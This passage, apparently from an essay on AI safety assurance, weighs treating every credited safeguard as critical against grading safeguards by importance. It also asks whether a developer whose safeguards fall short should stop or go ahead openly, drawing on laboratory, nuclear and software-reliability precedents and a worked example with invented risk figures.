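The result is about 7%, more than 60 times the official figure, and almost all of it comes from the one chance in ten that the new assessment is wrong. The old figure deserves little trust either. An earlier committee found the 2010 assessment "not entirely adequate or valid", according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the NBAF Site-Specific Risk Assessment*, and thought it understated the risks. The true risk could be anywhere in a very wide range. The National Research Council stressed that faults in the assessment did not imply faults in the building, so the laboratory might even have been safe enough, but nobody had a good reason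 to believe the official figure of 0.11%.

### Every credited safeguard, or only the important ones

If developers cannot prove everything, they have to decide where to focus their effort. One policy is to treat every credited safeguard as safety-critical. Ranking safeguards by importance would rely on the same risk estimate that may be wrong, so a low-ranked safeguard could turn out to be the one that matters. British offshore law avoids this problem by classifying equipment according to its purpose. An AI developer also has far fewer safeguards than a nuclear plant has valves, so it could perhaps treat them all alike.

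Skilled people are scarce, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineering for extreme risks takes a massive investment. A company that divides its effort equally between a dozen safeguards may leave them all below the standard that the most important one needs. The company would also have a reason to stop counting the minor safeguards in its risk estimate. Its stated risk would then rise, which would be honest, but it might also stop maintaining those safeguards.

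The alternative is to grade safeguards by importance, as nuclear and process plants do. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's general view that the confidence required should rise with the stakes. They contrast a cut-down form of assurance for devices such as home fridges with a full case for a safety-critical system.

Even if the ranking is right, grading depends on somebody knowing what each grade achieves. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that engineers who used IEC 61508, the general standard behind safety integrity levels, still did not agree on what reliability they could infer from a system's makers having followed the practices for its level. AI developers do not even have an agreed set of practices for each level.

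Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates easy checks from laborious ones. Confirming that a safeguard is switched on everywhere takes little effort, so developers should do it for every safeguard they credit. Attacks by hundreds of skilled people take far more effort, and developers can reserve them for the safeguards that the zero-credit test identifies, alone or as a group. An error in the ranking would then do less damage, because even a low-graded safeguard would at least be running.

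### Stopping, or going ahead in public

None of this settles what a developer should do if its most important safeguards still fall short of the proof they need. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the owner of critical software in this position can deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a weaker requirement, at least at first. They thought accepting a weaker requirement should be an openly political decision about how much risk society will accept, and that nobody should stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

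The case for refusing to go ahead is strongest where a mistake is permanent. Bloomfield and Rushby want decision-makers to ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether they could recover from it. A company can release a slightly unreliable translation tool and improve it from complaints, but it cannot learn from a pandemic in this way. A firm refusal would also change what engineers build, because they could use only safeguards that can be assured. Otherwise, a developer has little reason to choose a guard that is easy to check over a filter that works well in demonstrations.

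One company's decision to stop does not bind its rivals. If a careful developer stops for several years, others will probably take its customers and staff, and people who take fewer precautions may build the same technology. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have made versions of this argument, as earlier sections described. A company may also break its promise to stop once keeping it becomes expensive, which would leave everyone who relied on the promise worse off than if the company had promised less.

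So a developer might accept weaker assurance, publish what it can and cannot show, and carry on. This argument requires that enough of its customers would move to less careful developers if it closed. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers have equal numbers of customers and that risk is proportional to use. Four of them each cause a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, and the careful one causes 0.5%, for a total of about 4.5%. If the careful developer closes and all its customers go to the others, the total rises to 5%. If fewer than half of them do, the total falls below 4.5%, so closing would reduce the risk.

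In general, a developer reduces risk by staying in business only if the share of its customers who would switch to a rival if it left is larger than its own risk divided by the rival's. A developer that is no safer than its rivals therefore can't reduce risk by staying. Competition can also cancel the benefit. If the careful developer's presence makes the other four hurry and raises their risk by one eighth, the total is back at 5%.

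The argument that a developer should go ahead because its rivals would do worse works only if that developer really is safer, and weak assurance cannot establish that. Every developer can say that it is the careful one, and presumably most believe it. A developer that relies on this argument therefore needs good evidence about its safeguards at least as much as one that claims its risk is acceptable. It also needs some evidence about its rivals, which it usually doesn't have.

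Publishing the evidence lets outsiders compare developers and challenge a developer's claim to be safer than others. This helps little if nobody can act on what the outsiders find. It also does not stop standards from slipping across the industry when developers measure their risk against one another, as Stelling and colleagues feared. A government that can set the same requirement for every developer avoids this problem at home but still faces it with developers in other countries.
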